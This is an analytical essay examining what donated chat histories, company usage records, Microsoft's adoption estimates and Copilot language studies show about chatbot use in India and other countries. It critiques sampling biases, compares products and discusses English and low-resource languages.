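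The difference in dates probably explains part of the programming gap. The larger WildChat release ends in July 2025, while the donated histories continue until February 2026. Writing and technical help were the most common categories in the donors' early conversations, but practical guidance and information had overtaken them by 2025. Even if programming had been twice as common among Indian donors during WildChat's period as in their histories overall, it would still have made up only 15% of their conversations, less than half of WildChat's share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have released the topic and month of each donated conversation, so other researchers could compare the same months.

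Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who used each service. An Indian who wanted a recipe could open ChatGPT, while a software developer was more likely to know about Hugging Face and to want GPT-4 for free. Including only people with at least ten conversations may have widened the gap, if developers came back more often than other visitors.

But the same person may also use two sites differently. A developer might test code on a public research page and keep questions about an illness for a private account. The programming gap would then partly reflect which site people were using, and it could appear even if the two groups of users were identical.

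### Who hands over a chat history

Donated histories may describe ordinary ChatGPT use better than WildChat does, but the donors were also an unusual group. In India, 77% of them were men and more than half were aged 18 to 25. The researchers describe their participants as digitally literate and largely proficient in English.

The shortage of women has little effect on the main results for India. Personal conversations made up 63% of the total for men and 58% for women, so weighting the sexes equally would lower the overall figure by only about one point. Programming was 1.9 points more common among men, and equal weighting would reduce its share from 7.6% to about 7%. Even if all of WildChat's Indian users had been men, the difference between men and women would explain almost none of the gap.

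The personal share varied more with age in some countries than in others. In India, it was at least 60% in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 25, it was 45% in Nigeria and 49% in Pakistan, where many conversations were about coursework. In a younger Nigerian sample, the personal share could therefore have been below half.

The recruitment method is harder to correct for. Donors were paid at least the local minimum wage for the time they were expected to spend, which is a better offer for a student than for a salaried engineer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that a sample of office workers would show more use for work, and that recruiting gig workers probably increased the share of conversations about earning money online.

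The spring version argued that recruitment was unlikely to fully explain the pattern, because the same pattern did not appear in Brazil or Nigeria. But earning money online was among the 15 largest topics in Brazil too, and among the five largest in Brazilian work conversations. Clickworker may also attract different kinds of people in each country, as other online panels do.

Donated histories come only from people willing to share a complete history, which adds another kind of selection. As in Khona's study, people could hold back sensitive messages, here by refusing the payment or deleting conversations first. Donated histories may therefore underrepresent sensitive subjects, while WildChat may overrepresent sexual ones because it was anonymous. The researchers do not report how many people declined.

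Very active users also count for more. A quarter of the Indian donors had 11 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had at least 197. When health makes up 8% of conversations, the share of people who ask about health could be higher or lower, because many people might ask occasionally or a few might ask every day.

Later papers do not necessarily study new people. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines health conversations from the same panel of donors. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) analyses histories from 1,057 Clickworker participants in the same four countries, including 212 Indians who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. People willing to share that much may be even less typical.

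### Donors in the United States and Europe

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people on Prolific. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The median donor in the four-country study had 60 conversations, so more than half of that study's donors would not have qualified. Of the 2.6 million users in the larger WildChat release, only 837 would have qualified.

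*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) required participants to have had more than 50 conversations with an AI system and to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal or subjective matters. Their histories can show how such use develops over time, but not how common it is among all users. A smaller American study, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella summarise, collected 48,495 conversations from 82 adults.

Karnam and colleagues also asked their donors what they used ChatGPT for, and 45% named medical advice. In the donors' histories, health was the most common topic but made up only 10% of conversations. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of donors and the second is a share of conversations.

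In their results, health also came first among Americans and Europeans, so a shortage of doctors is not needed to explain why it ranks so high in India and Brazil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that people in those two countries turn to ChatGPT partly because medical advice can be expensive or hard to get, and they note that both countries have far fewer doctors per person than rich countries do. That may be true for some users. The studies grouped their topics differently, so their percentages cannot be compared to tell whether Indians or Brazilians ask about health more often than Americans and Europeans do.

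## What company usage records include and leave out

A chatbot company holds the records of everyone who uses its product, so its researchers can draw a random sample without asking anyone to take part or to remember what they did. This avoids faulty memory and the self-selection that comes with donated chat histories, but the sampling frame includes only that company's users. It leaves out non-users and people who use only rival products.

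### A random sample of ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the researchers drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. Software classified the messages, so the researchers did not read them.

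The sample covers only logged-in adults on consumer plans. Leaving out minors matters more in countries with young populations, such as India, where Central Square Foundation found many children using generative AI for learning.

Leaving out business plans can distort trends. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. If some employers bought business plans during that time, their staff's work messages would have disappeared from the data, raising the non-work share even if nobody used ChatGPT less for work.

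New users can have a similar effect. Suppose that early users devote 60% of their messages to work and newcomers devote 20%. Once newcomers send half of all messages, work's share of the total falls to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits.

Usage records, like the donated histories, give more weight to people who write more. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages. If each of them sent twice as many messages as an older user, they could send 47% of messages while making up only about 31% of users.

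OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* infers users' gender from their first names, using lists that include the US Social Security Administration's ranking of popular baby names. Typically feminine names rose from 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. OpenAI takes this increase as a sign that ChatGPT's users now resemble the general adult population.

The 52% figure for feminine names leaves out everyone whose name the researchers could not classify. If unclassifiable names are more common in countries where women make up a smaller share of ChatGPT users, the figure is too high. In India, where OpenAI used a separate dataset of names, a little over 40% of classifiable users had feminine names. Shared accounts could make the figure too low, because a woman who uses her husband's account counts as a man.

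### Young users and subscribers in India

OpenAI's India data come only from consumer plans, and the company says they probably understate business use. Users who say they are 18 to 24 send just under half of messages in India, and those aged 18 to 34 send about 80%.

In India, the share of messages sent by 18- to 24-year-olds is about three times their share of the adult population. OpenAI describes their share of messages as broadly consistent with India's population, about 40% of which is under 25, but that 40% includes children. About a quarter of Indians are under 15, so people aged 15 to 24 are only about 15% of the population, and those aged 18 to 24 are roughly 15% of adults.

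OpenAI also compares India with the world as a whole, where it says users aged 18 to 24 send about a third of messages. This is hard to reconcile with the worldwide figure of nearly half for ages 18 to 25, because leaving out 25-year-olds would lower the share only to about 40% if all eight ages sent equal numbers of messages. The two figures may cover different periods or treat users without a stated age differently. India's users are probably younger than average, but how much younger depends on which worldwide figure is right.

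OpenAI has said that ten big cities account for about half of India's AI users. Its India report gives no shares for cities, but ranks states by how much people use ChatGPT for coding. Telangana (which includes Hyderabad) comes first, followed by Karnataka (which includes Bangalore) and Tamil Nadu. This ranking covers only subscribers to the Go, Plus and Pro plans.

The finding that Indians use ChatGPT's data analysis tool about four times as much as the global median covers only Plus and Pro subscribers, and most ChatGPT users worldwide pay nothing. If a subscription costs the same everywhere, it takes a larger share of the average income in India than in the United States, so Indian subscribers are probably a more select group. That could explain some of India's apparent lead.

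### Where Claude's Indian users are

Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) analyses 975,160 conversations with Claude from 13 to 20 November 2025. India accounted for 5.8% of them, though it has about 18% of the world's people. India ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, but the ranking leaves out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample. Many of those countries probably use Claude even less, so India is not as close to the bottom worldwide as its rank suggests.

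Over half of Indian use came from Maharashtra (15.5%), Tamil Nadu (13.2%), Karnataka (12.7%) and Delhi (10.5%). These four had about 22% of India's population in the 2011 census, so use per person was almost four times as high there as in the rest of the country. Anthropic located users by their internet addresses, which can give the wrong location when someone connects through another place. These errors matter less for states than for cities.

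Anthropic concludes that India's established technology workforce, rather than the general public, drives AI adoption there. It names Hyderabad among the technology centres in the four states, but Hyderabad is in Telangana, which is not one of them. Better evidence for the conclusion is that software accounted for 45.2% of the Claude tasks from India that Anthropic could match to an occupation, the highest share of any country.

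Anthropic inferred the occupations from the tasks and did not ask people about their jobs. A student using Claude for a programming assignment would count towards the software share, and coursework made up 20.9% of Indian use. The data are good evidence that Indians use Claude heavily for programming, but weaker evidence about who those users are, and they cannot show who drives AI adoption in general.

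### Different products attract different people

The share of use that is for work depends more on the product than on whether the users are Indian:

| Share of consumer use that is for work | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, conversations | 51.3% | 46% |
| ChatGPT, messages | About 35% | About 30% |

India is about 5 points above the world average on both products, while Claude is about 16 points above ChatGPT both in India and worldwide. Some of the difference between products may come from how the companies classify use, and from one counting conversations while the other counts messages.

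Differences in classification are unlikely to explain all of the difference between reported ChatGPT and Claude use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied Anthropic's method of separating work, coursework and personal use to donated ChatGPT histories. In India, 62% of the donated conversations were personal, compared with 27.8% of Claude conversations. The donors were not a random sample of ChatGPT users, but the gap is so large that probably either Claude attracts more people who want help with work or the same people use the two products for different things.

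Anthropic also finds that people in poorer countries use Claude more for work and coursework and less for personal matters. This could reflect what people there need from AI, or it could mean that Claude's users there are so far mainly programmers and students, while its users in rich countries are more varied. The donated histories support the second explanation, since most conversations in all four countries were personal.

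Küstür (2026), in *Yapay zekâ kullanımı yüzde 18,8'e çıktı*, reports that education and learning make up a larger share of requests to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in the Global South than in the Global North. Küstür cautions that Copilot data alone cannot show what people use AI services for in general.

A company's records are least informative about countries it does not serve. For example, when OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, its user records would have made chatbot use there look close to zero. But Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which combines data on many companies' products, puts AI use at 16.4% of working-age people in China and 9.5% in Russia.

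### How Microsoft estimates adoption

Microsoft's estimate is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, summarise the calculation as:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

For the first part, the researchers use data from Windows computers whose owners agree to share it. The data includes visits to 19 AI services, among them ChatGPT, Claude, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian GigaChat. The researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) clarifies that the 90 minutes includes all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI.

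In parts of Europe, most users refuse to share their data. Where the share who agree is below the world average, the researchers blend the country's rate of AI use with the worldwide rate. For example, if people in a country are half as likely as average to share data, and the rate of AI use is 40% among those who share and 20% worldwide, the blended rate is 30%. This makes the estimate more stable but hides part of any real difference between the country and the rest of the world.

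For the second part, Misra and colleagues divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to get the total number of computers and tablets. They then divide by the working-age population and rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 10% and countries at or above the 90th percentile get 100%. If the lowest country had two devices per hundred people, the calculation would treat ten people in a hundred as having one. They added this minimum to avoid unrealistically low estimates, but it makes the figures for the poorest countries depend partly on an assumption.

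The third part uses the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead. Multiplying the share of people who use AI on a computer, *d*, by the ratio gives an estimate of the share who use it on a phone, *m*. To avoid counting people twice, they calculate:

total = *d* + *m* − *d* × *m*

If 30% of Microsoft users use AI and the method counts 40% of people as having a computer, *d* is 12%. If mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, *m* is 18%. The total is 12 + 18 − 2.2, or about 28%.

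The subtraction is accurate only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues say the true overlap is probably larger. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total in the example would be 18% instead of 28%. The researchers also assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers the same way as their other internet use, which they say is difficult to check. This second assumption matters most in countries like India, where many people go online only by phone.

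### Regional averages and comparisons with surveys

Misra and colleagues could make separate estimates for only 111 of the 147 economies they cover, and they used regional averages for the rest. Nigeria's figure for early 2026 is 10.1%, the same as for Ghana, Mali, Niger and eight other West African countries. It is therefore not independent evidence about Nigeria, and cannot be used to determine how far the 84% in Google's online survey was from the truth.

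To check their method, the researchers compared its results with how often people in each country search Google for "ChatGPT". They report that Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama rank high in search interest, and see this as support for their finding that demand is strong in developing countries. Sri Lanka is a poor example, because their estimate for it was 6.2%, compared with 15% worldwide. Searches may also be a poor measure of use, since regular users can open ChatGPT without searching for it.

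Surveys suggest that Microsoft's figures are too low in some countries. Microsoft puts use in the United States at 31.3% for early 2026. In Pew's February survey, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, even though Pew included people over 64, who use them least. In Britain, Microsoft's figure is 42.2%, while the BBC and Ipsos found 58%. People may exaggerate their use in surveys, but the gap could also arise because Microsoft's adjustment for phones is too small.

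Microsoft's ranking could still be roughly right if its data miss a similar proportion of users in every country. Its figure for India, 17.6%, is well below its US figure and fits the low rate implied by IAMAI and Kantar's household survey.

### Zambia's two adoption rates

Misra and colleagues also divide each country's estimate by the share of its population that is online. Some countries then look very different:

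| First half of 2025 | Share of working-age people using AI | Share of people online using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 12% | 34% |
| Pakistan | 10% | 33% |
| India | 14% | 20% |
| Denmark | 27% | 27% |
| Norway | 45% | 46% |

Zambia is far behind Denmark in the first column but ahead of it in the second. Both columns can be accurate because only about a third of Zambians are online.

The second column is less certain because it combines figures for different age groups. The estimates of AI use cover people aged 15 to 64, while the internet figures cover the whole population. If 45% of working-age Zambians were online, the rate of AI use among them would be 26% instead of 34%.

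Dividing by internet share can produce implausible results for countries that have only a regional average. Burundi gets the East African average of 6.4%, although far fewer people are online there than in Kenya. Dividing that by Burundi's own internet share gives 55%, which is higher than Norway's figure. Misra and colleagues leave such countries out when they compare the 15 countries with the lowest internet access to the rest.

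In those 15 countries, 23% of people online used AI on average, compared with 20% in the other countries with their own estimates. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is lack of internet access, not lack of demand. Access is necessary, but the comparison does not show that people who are offline would use AI at the same rate if they had it. Nearly all Danes are online, but only a third of Zambians are, and that third probably has more money and schooling than the rest.

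If every Zambian came online and 10% of the newcomers used AI, the national rate would be about 18%, not 34%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers may have weaker digital skills and adopt AI more slowly.

### Faster growth with a widening gap

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones by May 2025. Microsoft reports that the adoption gap between rich and poor countries is widening. Both can be true because adoption in poor countries can grow at a faster rate from a low starting point while rising by fewer percentage points.

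Suppose that use rises from 2% to 6% in a poor country and from 20% to 28% in a rich one. Use has grown by 200% in the poor country and by 40% in the rich one, so the poor country's growth rate is five times as high. But the gap between them has widened from 18 to 22 percentage points. To keep the gap at 18, the poor country would have had to reach 10%.

Microsoft's figures for India and the United States show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Between the second half of 2025 and early 2026, use rose from 15.7% to 17.6% in India and from 28.3% to 31.3% in the United States. Use grew slightly faster proportionally in India, by 12% compared with 11%, but the gap between the two countries widened from 12.6 to 13.7 percentage points.

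For the Global North and South as a whole, Microsoft's estimates are:

| Period | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

Küstür gives the latest worldwide rate as 18.8% and notes that this is not a share of the entire population. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 73.3%. The American rate was 33.0%, according to 凤凰网.

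Microsoft (2026) reported that adoption grew "nearly twice as fast" in the North as in the South in the second half of 2025. That compares a gain of 1.8 percentage points in the North with 1.0 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, both grew by about 8%. Microsoft's phrase and OpenAI's "over 4x" could seem to contradict each other about which countries are growing faster, but the two companies measure growth differently.

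The difference in measures does not explain everything, though. Microsoft's estimate rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so use did not grow faster in the South even proportionally. OpenAI's finding covers an earlier period and one product, and it compares the poorest countries with the richest. Microsoft's South includes China, where use rose by only 0.1 points in early 2026, and Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China are incomplete. Microsoft's figures also obscure growth in some of the poorest countries, because countries that share a regional average all appear to grow at the same rate.

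## English in chatbot conversations in 227 countries and territories

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) compared the purposes and languages of conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Daepp and Slaughter found that in Asia and Africa, more people wrote mainly in English than expected from the number who know the language. Some users may have chosen English because the chatbot worked better in it, but people who know English may also have been more likely to use a chatbot at all.

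### Up to 250 users from each country

Daepp and Slaughter drew up to 250 users at random from each country or territory, and up to 20 conversations from each user, for a total of 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations. The sample averages 242 users per country, so a small island has almost the same weight as India. The design helps compare countries, since 250 users are enough to estimate a percentage to within about 6 points. But Daepp and Slaughter point out that the combined figures do not represent Copilot use worldwide.

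The study excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations in order to focus on people who found the chatbot useful enough to return. Someone who asked two questions in Hausa, got poor answers and gave up would therefore be missing from the data.

A language model sorted each conversation by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure. Two human reviewers agreed on only 70% of the conversations they labeled, and when they agreed, the model's label matched theirs 80.5% of the time.

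Schooling was the most common purpose in two-thirds of countries. Poorer countries tended to have a larger share of users who mainly wanted help with schooling (rank correlation −0.64). Paid work was also a more common purpose in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

More Copilot users had at least one leisure conversation (68%) than at least one about schooling (58%). But about 34% of all users devoted most of their conversations to schooling, compared with 21% for leisure.

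### Why schooling might be more common in poorer countries

Daepp and Slaughter offer three possible explanations. One is that students adopt chatbots before other people do, and poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption. Suppose students are 10% of adults in both a rich country and a poor one. If 60% of students and 40% of other adults in the rich country use Copilot, students are 14% of Copilot users there. If 30% of students and 3% of other adults in the poor country use it, students are 53% of users there. Schooling would then be far more common in the poor country's conversations, even if students in both countries used Copilot for the same things.

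Another possible explanation is that people in rich countries pay for a different chatbot for work and keep Copilot for leisure. That fits the finding that paid work takes up a smaller share of Copilot use in rich countries. However, Anthropic found a similar pattern on Claude, with more work and coursework in poorer countries. If workers in rich countries had moved from Copilot to Claude, Claude should show the opposite pattern. They may have moved to ChatGPT or to business plans instead.

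Finally, people in poorer countries may really need more help with learning. But the conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories are mostly personal, which suggests that, as with Claude, differences in who uses the chatbot matter more.

The definition of schooling may also have contributed. It includes any formal or structured question that could appear in a school assignment. A person who learned English at school may phrase an ordinary question more formally than a native speaker would, and the software might then count it as schooling.

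### English speakers can dominate without anyone switching

Daepp and Slaughter used software to identify the main language of each Copilot user's conversations. For each country, they compared the share of users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who know it. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, it was generally larger.

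This comparison involves two different groups, because the people who use a chatbot may know English much more often than the rest of the population. In an invented country, 20% of adults know English and half of them use a chatbot, while only 5% of the others do:

| | Share of adults | Share of the group using chatbots | Users per 100 adults | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know English | 20% | 50% | 10 | 71% |
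| Do not know English | 80% | 5% | 4 | 29% |
| All adults | 100% | 14% | 14 | 100% |

If English speakers already write in English whenever they use a computer, English could be the main language of 71% of users when only 20% of adults know it, without the chatbot having caused anyone to switch languages.

Switching alone could not produce such an excess. If people who know English were no more likely than others to use chatbots, they would make up 20% of users, and the share of English could not exceed 20% even if all of them wrote in it. The result from Asia and Africa is therefore evidence that English speakers are overrepresented among Copilot's regular users, unless the population estimates are too low. Daepp and Slaughter call those estimates noisy, but they used the higher of two figures for each country, which makes a false excess less likely.

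Language choice still affects the size of the gap. If half of the ten English speakers in the example preferred to write in another language, English would be the main language of 36% of users instead of 71%. Many Europeans who know English seem to prefer another language. Indians and Nigerians who know English may write in it because chatbots handle Hindi or Yoruba less well, but also because they studied in English and use it at work.

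The example does not explain why half of English speakers use chatbots and so few others do. English speakers may have more money, more schooling and better internet access. Or the others may have tried a chatbot in their own language and given up, in which case language did keep them from using chatbots. Either explanation would produce the same figures in Copilot's records.

### When people who speak another language write in English

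To tell whether people change language for a chatbot, researchers need to know which languages those people speak elsewhere. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu. Papiamentu, spelled Papiamento in Aruba, is a creole with roughly 250,000 to 350,000 speakers.

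Most of the students mainly spoke Papiamentu with their families (74%) and friends (83%), while 60% mainly used Dutch at university and 67% mainly used English with AI. The same people answered all four questions, so a shortage of non-English speakers among chatbot users cannot explain the difference.

Each student also had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about local food and traditions. The combined share of messages in Papiamentu and Spanish rose from 15% in the university conversation to 24% in the cultural one, though in so small a sample the rise could be due to chance. The share rose from 3% to 22% among the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5 and showed no real change among the 24 who talked to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the researchers had not assigned the models at random.

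The chatbot opened every conversation in English, which probably encouraged people to reply in English. Every student also discussed university first, and some may have used more Papiamentu in the second conversation because they had learned from the first that the chatbot could answer in it.

In a comparison group of 20 international medical students in Curaçao, 99% of messages about university were in English, compared with 87% of messages about culture, where the other languages included Urdu and Punjabi. As with the donated histories, a study limited to English would miss a larger share of messages on some subjects than on others.

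Bush and colleagues suggest that students may have avoided Papiamentu because they expected the chatbot to handle it badly. They did not ask the students if this was why, and other explanations are possible.

Sometimes the task requires English. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose from 3.8% in 2021 to 19.3% in 2024 in countries where English is not the main language, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking countries. The 2021 figures predate ChatGPT and probably include many false detections, but the faster growth suggests that weaker English can be a reason to use a chatbot more. A Brazilian scientist who uses a chatbot to polish an English manuscript would add to the English in the company's records, even if they preferred Portuguese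 for everything else.

Cost can be another reason to use English. AI companies often charge software developers by the token, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) shows that African languages need more tokens than English for the same text. With one of OpenAI's recent methods for splitting text into tokens, Hausa needs about 1.4 times as many, Yoruba 1.9 times and Amharic 7.4 times, but with Gemma 4's method from Google, Amharic needs 2.5 times as many. People using a free chatbot do not pay by the token, but a developer building an Amharic service might save money by having it work in English.

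Asking in English does not always get better answers. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models on questions about everyday situations in particular cultures. When the questions were translated into English, accuracy was 36.4%, about 8% lower than in the original languages. A student in Curaçao might therefore get the best answers by asking about economics in English and about a local dish in Papiamentu.

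### Mixing languages in one conversation

Daepp and Slaughter's method assigns each user one main language, which makes people who alternate between two languages hard to classify. It counts someone who has 55% of their conversations in English and 45% in Tagalog only as an English user.

Students in Curaçao and Aruba rarely mixed languages within a message. Of their 479 messages, 13 contained more than one language, most often English with Dutch or Papiamentu. Students who described themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages between messages less often. They may have learned to stick to one language, though the study was too small to establish this.

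A chatbot's behaviour can discourage people from mixing languages. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that combined Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable. When the chatbot mixed languages at random or ungrammatically, as in "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it. If people stop mixing languages with chatbots after such experiences, chat logs will understate how often they mix them with friends.

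The language of a chatbot's reply is also poor evidence of which language the user knows best. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tested two small models on messages combining Korean and English. Both mostly replied in the main language of the latest message, and other signs of how well the user knew each language had little effect.

### The score of 65

Daepp and Slaughter also compared how often each language appeared with how well language models perform in it. They measured performance by averaging the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, which tests models on exam questions in many languages. Most languages scoring below about 65 appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that, languages with higher scores generally appeared more often.

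| Region | Languages tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6 |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1 |
| Africa | 5 | 41.3 |

The scores come from 15 different models, not specifically from the one behind Copilot, so they do not measure the answers these users received. A score of 65 is therefore not necessarily the quality a model must reach before people will use it in their own language. Speakers of languages with a lot of text online also tend to be richer and to have been online for longer. That could make these languages common among chatbot users even if the quality of the answers had no effect on anyone's choice.

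The sampling method may also have helped create the threshold. Because each country supplied at most 250 users, a language spoken in only one country was unlikely to be common in the sample. If 25,000 users wrote mainly in English, such a language would have only 1% as many users even if all 250 people sampled in that country wrote mainly in it. Users of Spanish, French and Portuguese could come from many countries, and models also perform well in these languages. Daepp and Slaughter do not describe any adjustment for this.

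Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, which could together have supplied about 5,000 users, yet it also appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. The number of countries cannot explain why it was rare, so Arabic is better evidence than Japanese or Thai that something kept people from using their own language with Copilot.

Researchers could largely avoid the sampling problem by comparing languages within countries. For example, they could check whether Copilot users in Kenya who speak both Swahili and English use Swahili in a larger share of their conversations after Copilot switches to a new model that handles it better.

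### Adoption in countries with low-resource languages

Copilot's records cannot show how many people don't use chatbots at all because of language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) examines this question by comparing countries. In 2025, an estimated 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries with a low-resource main language, compared with 21.3% in other countries.

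After the researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age, the adoption gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so most of the original gap is associated with those factors. The paper's headline figure of about 20% comes from dividing the 2.1 points by the 10% adoption rate in these countries. Adoption is about 17% lower than the 12.1% that the model predicts for the same countries without the language disadvantage.

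The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4% to 38% of the adoption rate in low-resource-language countries. Two of the three other methods the researchers tried gave intervals that just included zero. Weighting the other countries to resemble those with low-resource languages reduced the comparison group's effective sample size to only about 21 countries.

Misra and colleagues conclude that language independently drives the gap, but they did not adjust for education or literacy. If many countries with low-resource languages have worse schools, some of the remaining 2.1 points may be due to schooling.

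Classifying whole countries by language is also difficult. The researchers put Angola, Benin and Cameroon in the high-resource group, although many people there speak low-resource languages. They put Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource group, although its official language is French, like Benin's. If such errors are random, they make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap is larger than the estimate. The researchers report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps.

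Their adoption figures are Microsoft's estimates, so they cannot show any effect of language among countries that share a regional average.

Language probably explains only a small part of the gap in chatbot use between rich and poor countries. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that in May 2025, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. If visits per internet user in the low-income countries rose by a fifth, the ratio would still be about 40. Mahler and colleagues count the lack of data in local languages among the obstacles, but a 5-gigabyte mobile data package in low-income countries also costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget.

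### English fluency predicts Google use too

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, measured English directly, using a national proficiency score from 0 to 1. They compared it with estimates of website traffic from April 2023 to March 2024. Their model can be summarised as:

log of ChatGPT visits per internet user = effect of English + effects of other national traits + effect of the quarter

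The other traits included income, the share of young adults, internet speed, literacy and types of jobs. Among countries similar in these respects, a country with an English score 0.1 higher had about 13% more ChatGPT visits per internet user.

Liu and Wang suggest several reasons, including ChatGPT's better performance in English and the dominance of English online. But they found nearly the same relationship for Google, where an English score 0.1 higher went with about 10% more visits. The difference between the two websites could be due to chance. Much of the relationship may therefore have nothing to do with chatbots. For example, countries with better English may have more office jobs that involve the internet, even after accounting for the other traits in the model.

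The comparison does not rule out a special advantage for English on ChatGPT. Given the statistical uncertainty, the effect of a 0.1 higher score could be anywhere from about 2% smaller to 7% larger for ChatGPT than for Google.

There is also less data on English than the model's 670 observations suggest. These are quarterly figures for about 168 countries, and Liu and Wang used the same annual English score for each quarter of a year. Only 102 countries had a score, so the researchers predicted scores for the others from income, population and region. Counting the repeated quarters as separate evidence makes the results look more precise than they are. If each country's four quarters counted as one observation, the margin of error would double, but the relationship with English would still be clear.

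Even a precise country-level relationship between English and ChatGPT use would not show who within a country uses it. The Philippines, for instance, had far more ChatGPT traffic than its income would predict, which Liu and Wang attribute to its large technology and outsourcing industries. English may have helped to attract those jobs, while the workers may use ChatGPT for the work itself. A shopkeeper in Manila who learned English would not necessarily start using a chatbot.

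Liu and Wang do not claim a causal relationship, but they recommend investing in both English skills and AI for other languages. Daepp and Slaughter warn against treating language as a gap in people's skills, since that puts the burden on users instead of on the companies that build the models. The evidence from Google supports their caution, because it is unclear whether better English would increase chatbot use in particular.

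### Have better models brought in new users?

Models have improved in many languages since 2024. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese on a widely used knowledge test, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%).

Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. The company attributes the growth in Asia partly to better support for local languages and to chatbots that can use speech and pictures as well as text. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but new image tools and government policies could also have contributed. El Salvador and Russia were also among the fifteen fastest-growing countries, with increases of about 25%, although models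 already handled Spanish and Russian well.

Microsoft does not report how many people speak to chatbots, so the effect of speech is unknown. Speech could matter most for people who speak a language every day but rarely write it. A study of typed conversations would miss them, as an English questionnaire does.

ChatGPT use has also shifted away from English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active adult users on individual plans now write mainly in another language, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown the most in percentage terms since July 2023.

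Arabic is prominent in OpenAI's figures but was rare in the 2024 Copilot data. Better models may partly explain the difference, but OpenAI also counts users of a different product and does not limit the number from each country. Its figures also do not show whether people have changed language. The share of Uzbek could have risen because existing users switched from Russian, or because new users joined who had only ever written in Uzbek. Only the second would mean that ChatGPT was reaching people previously excluded by language.

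AI models have improved unevenly in African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models that companies have since replaced, and all of them did better on average in English than in African languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but did much worse in Yoruba and Wolof. Identifying a topic is much easier than giving useful advice, so the good results do not show that Swahili speakers get answers as helpful as those English speakers get.

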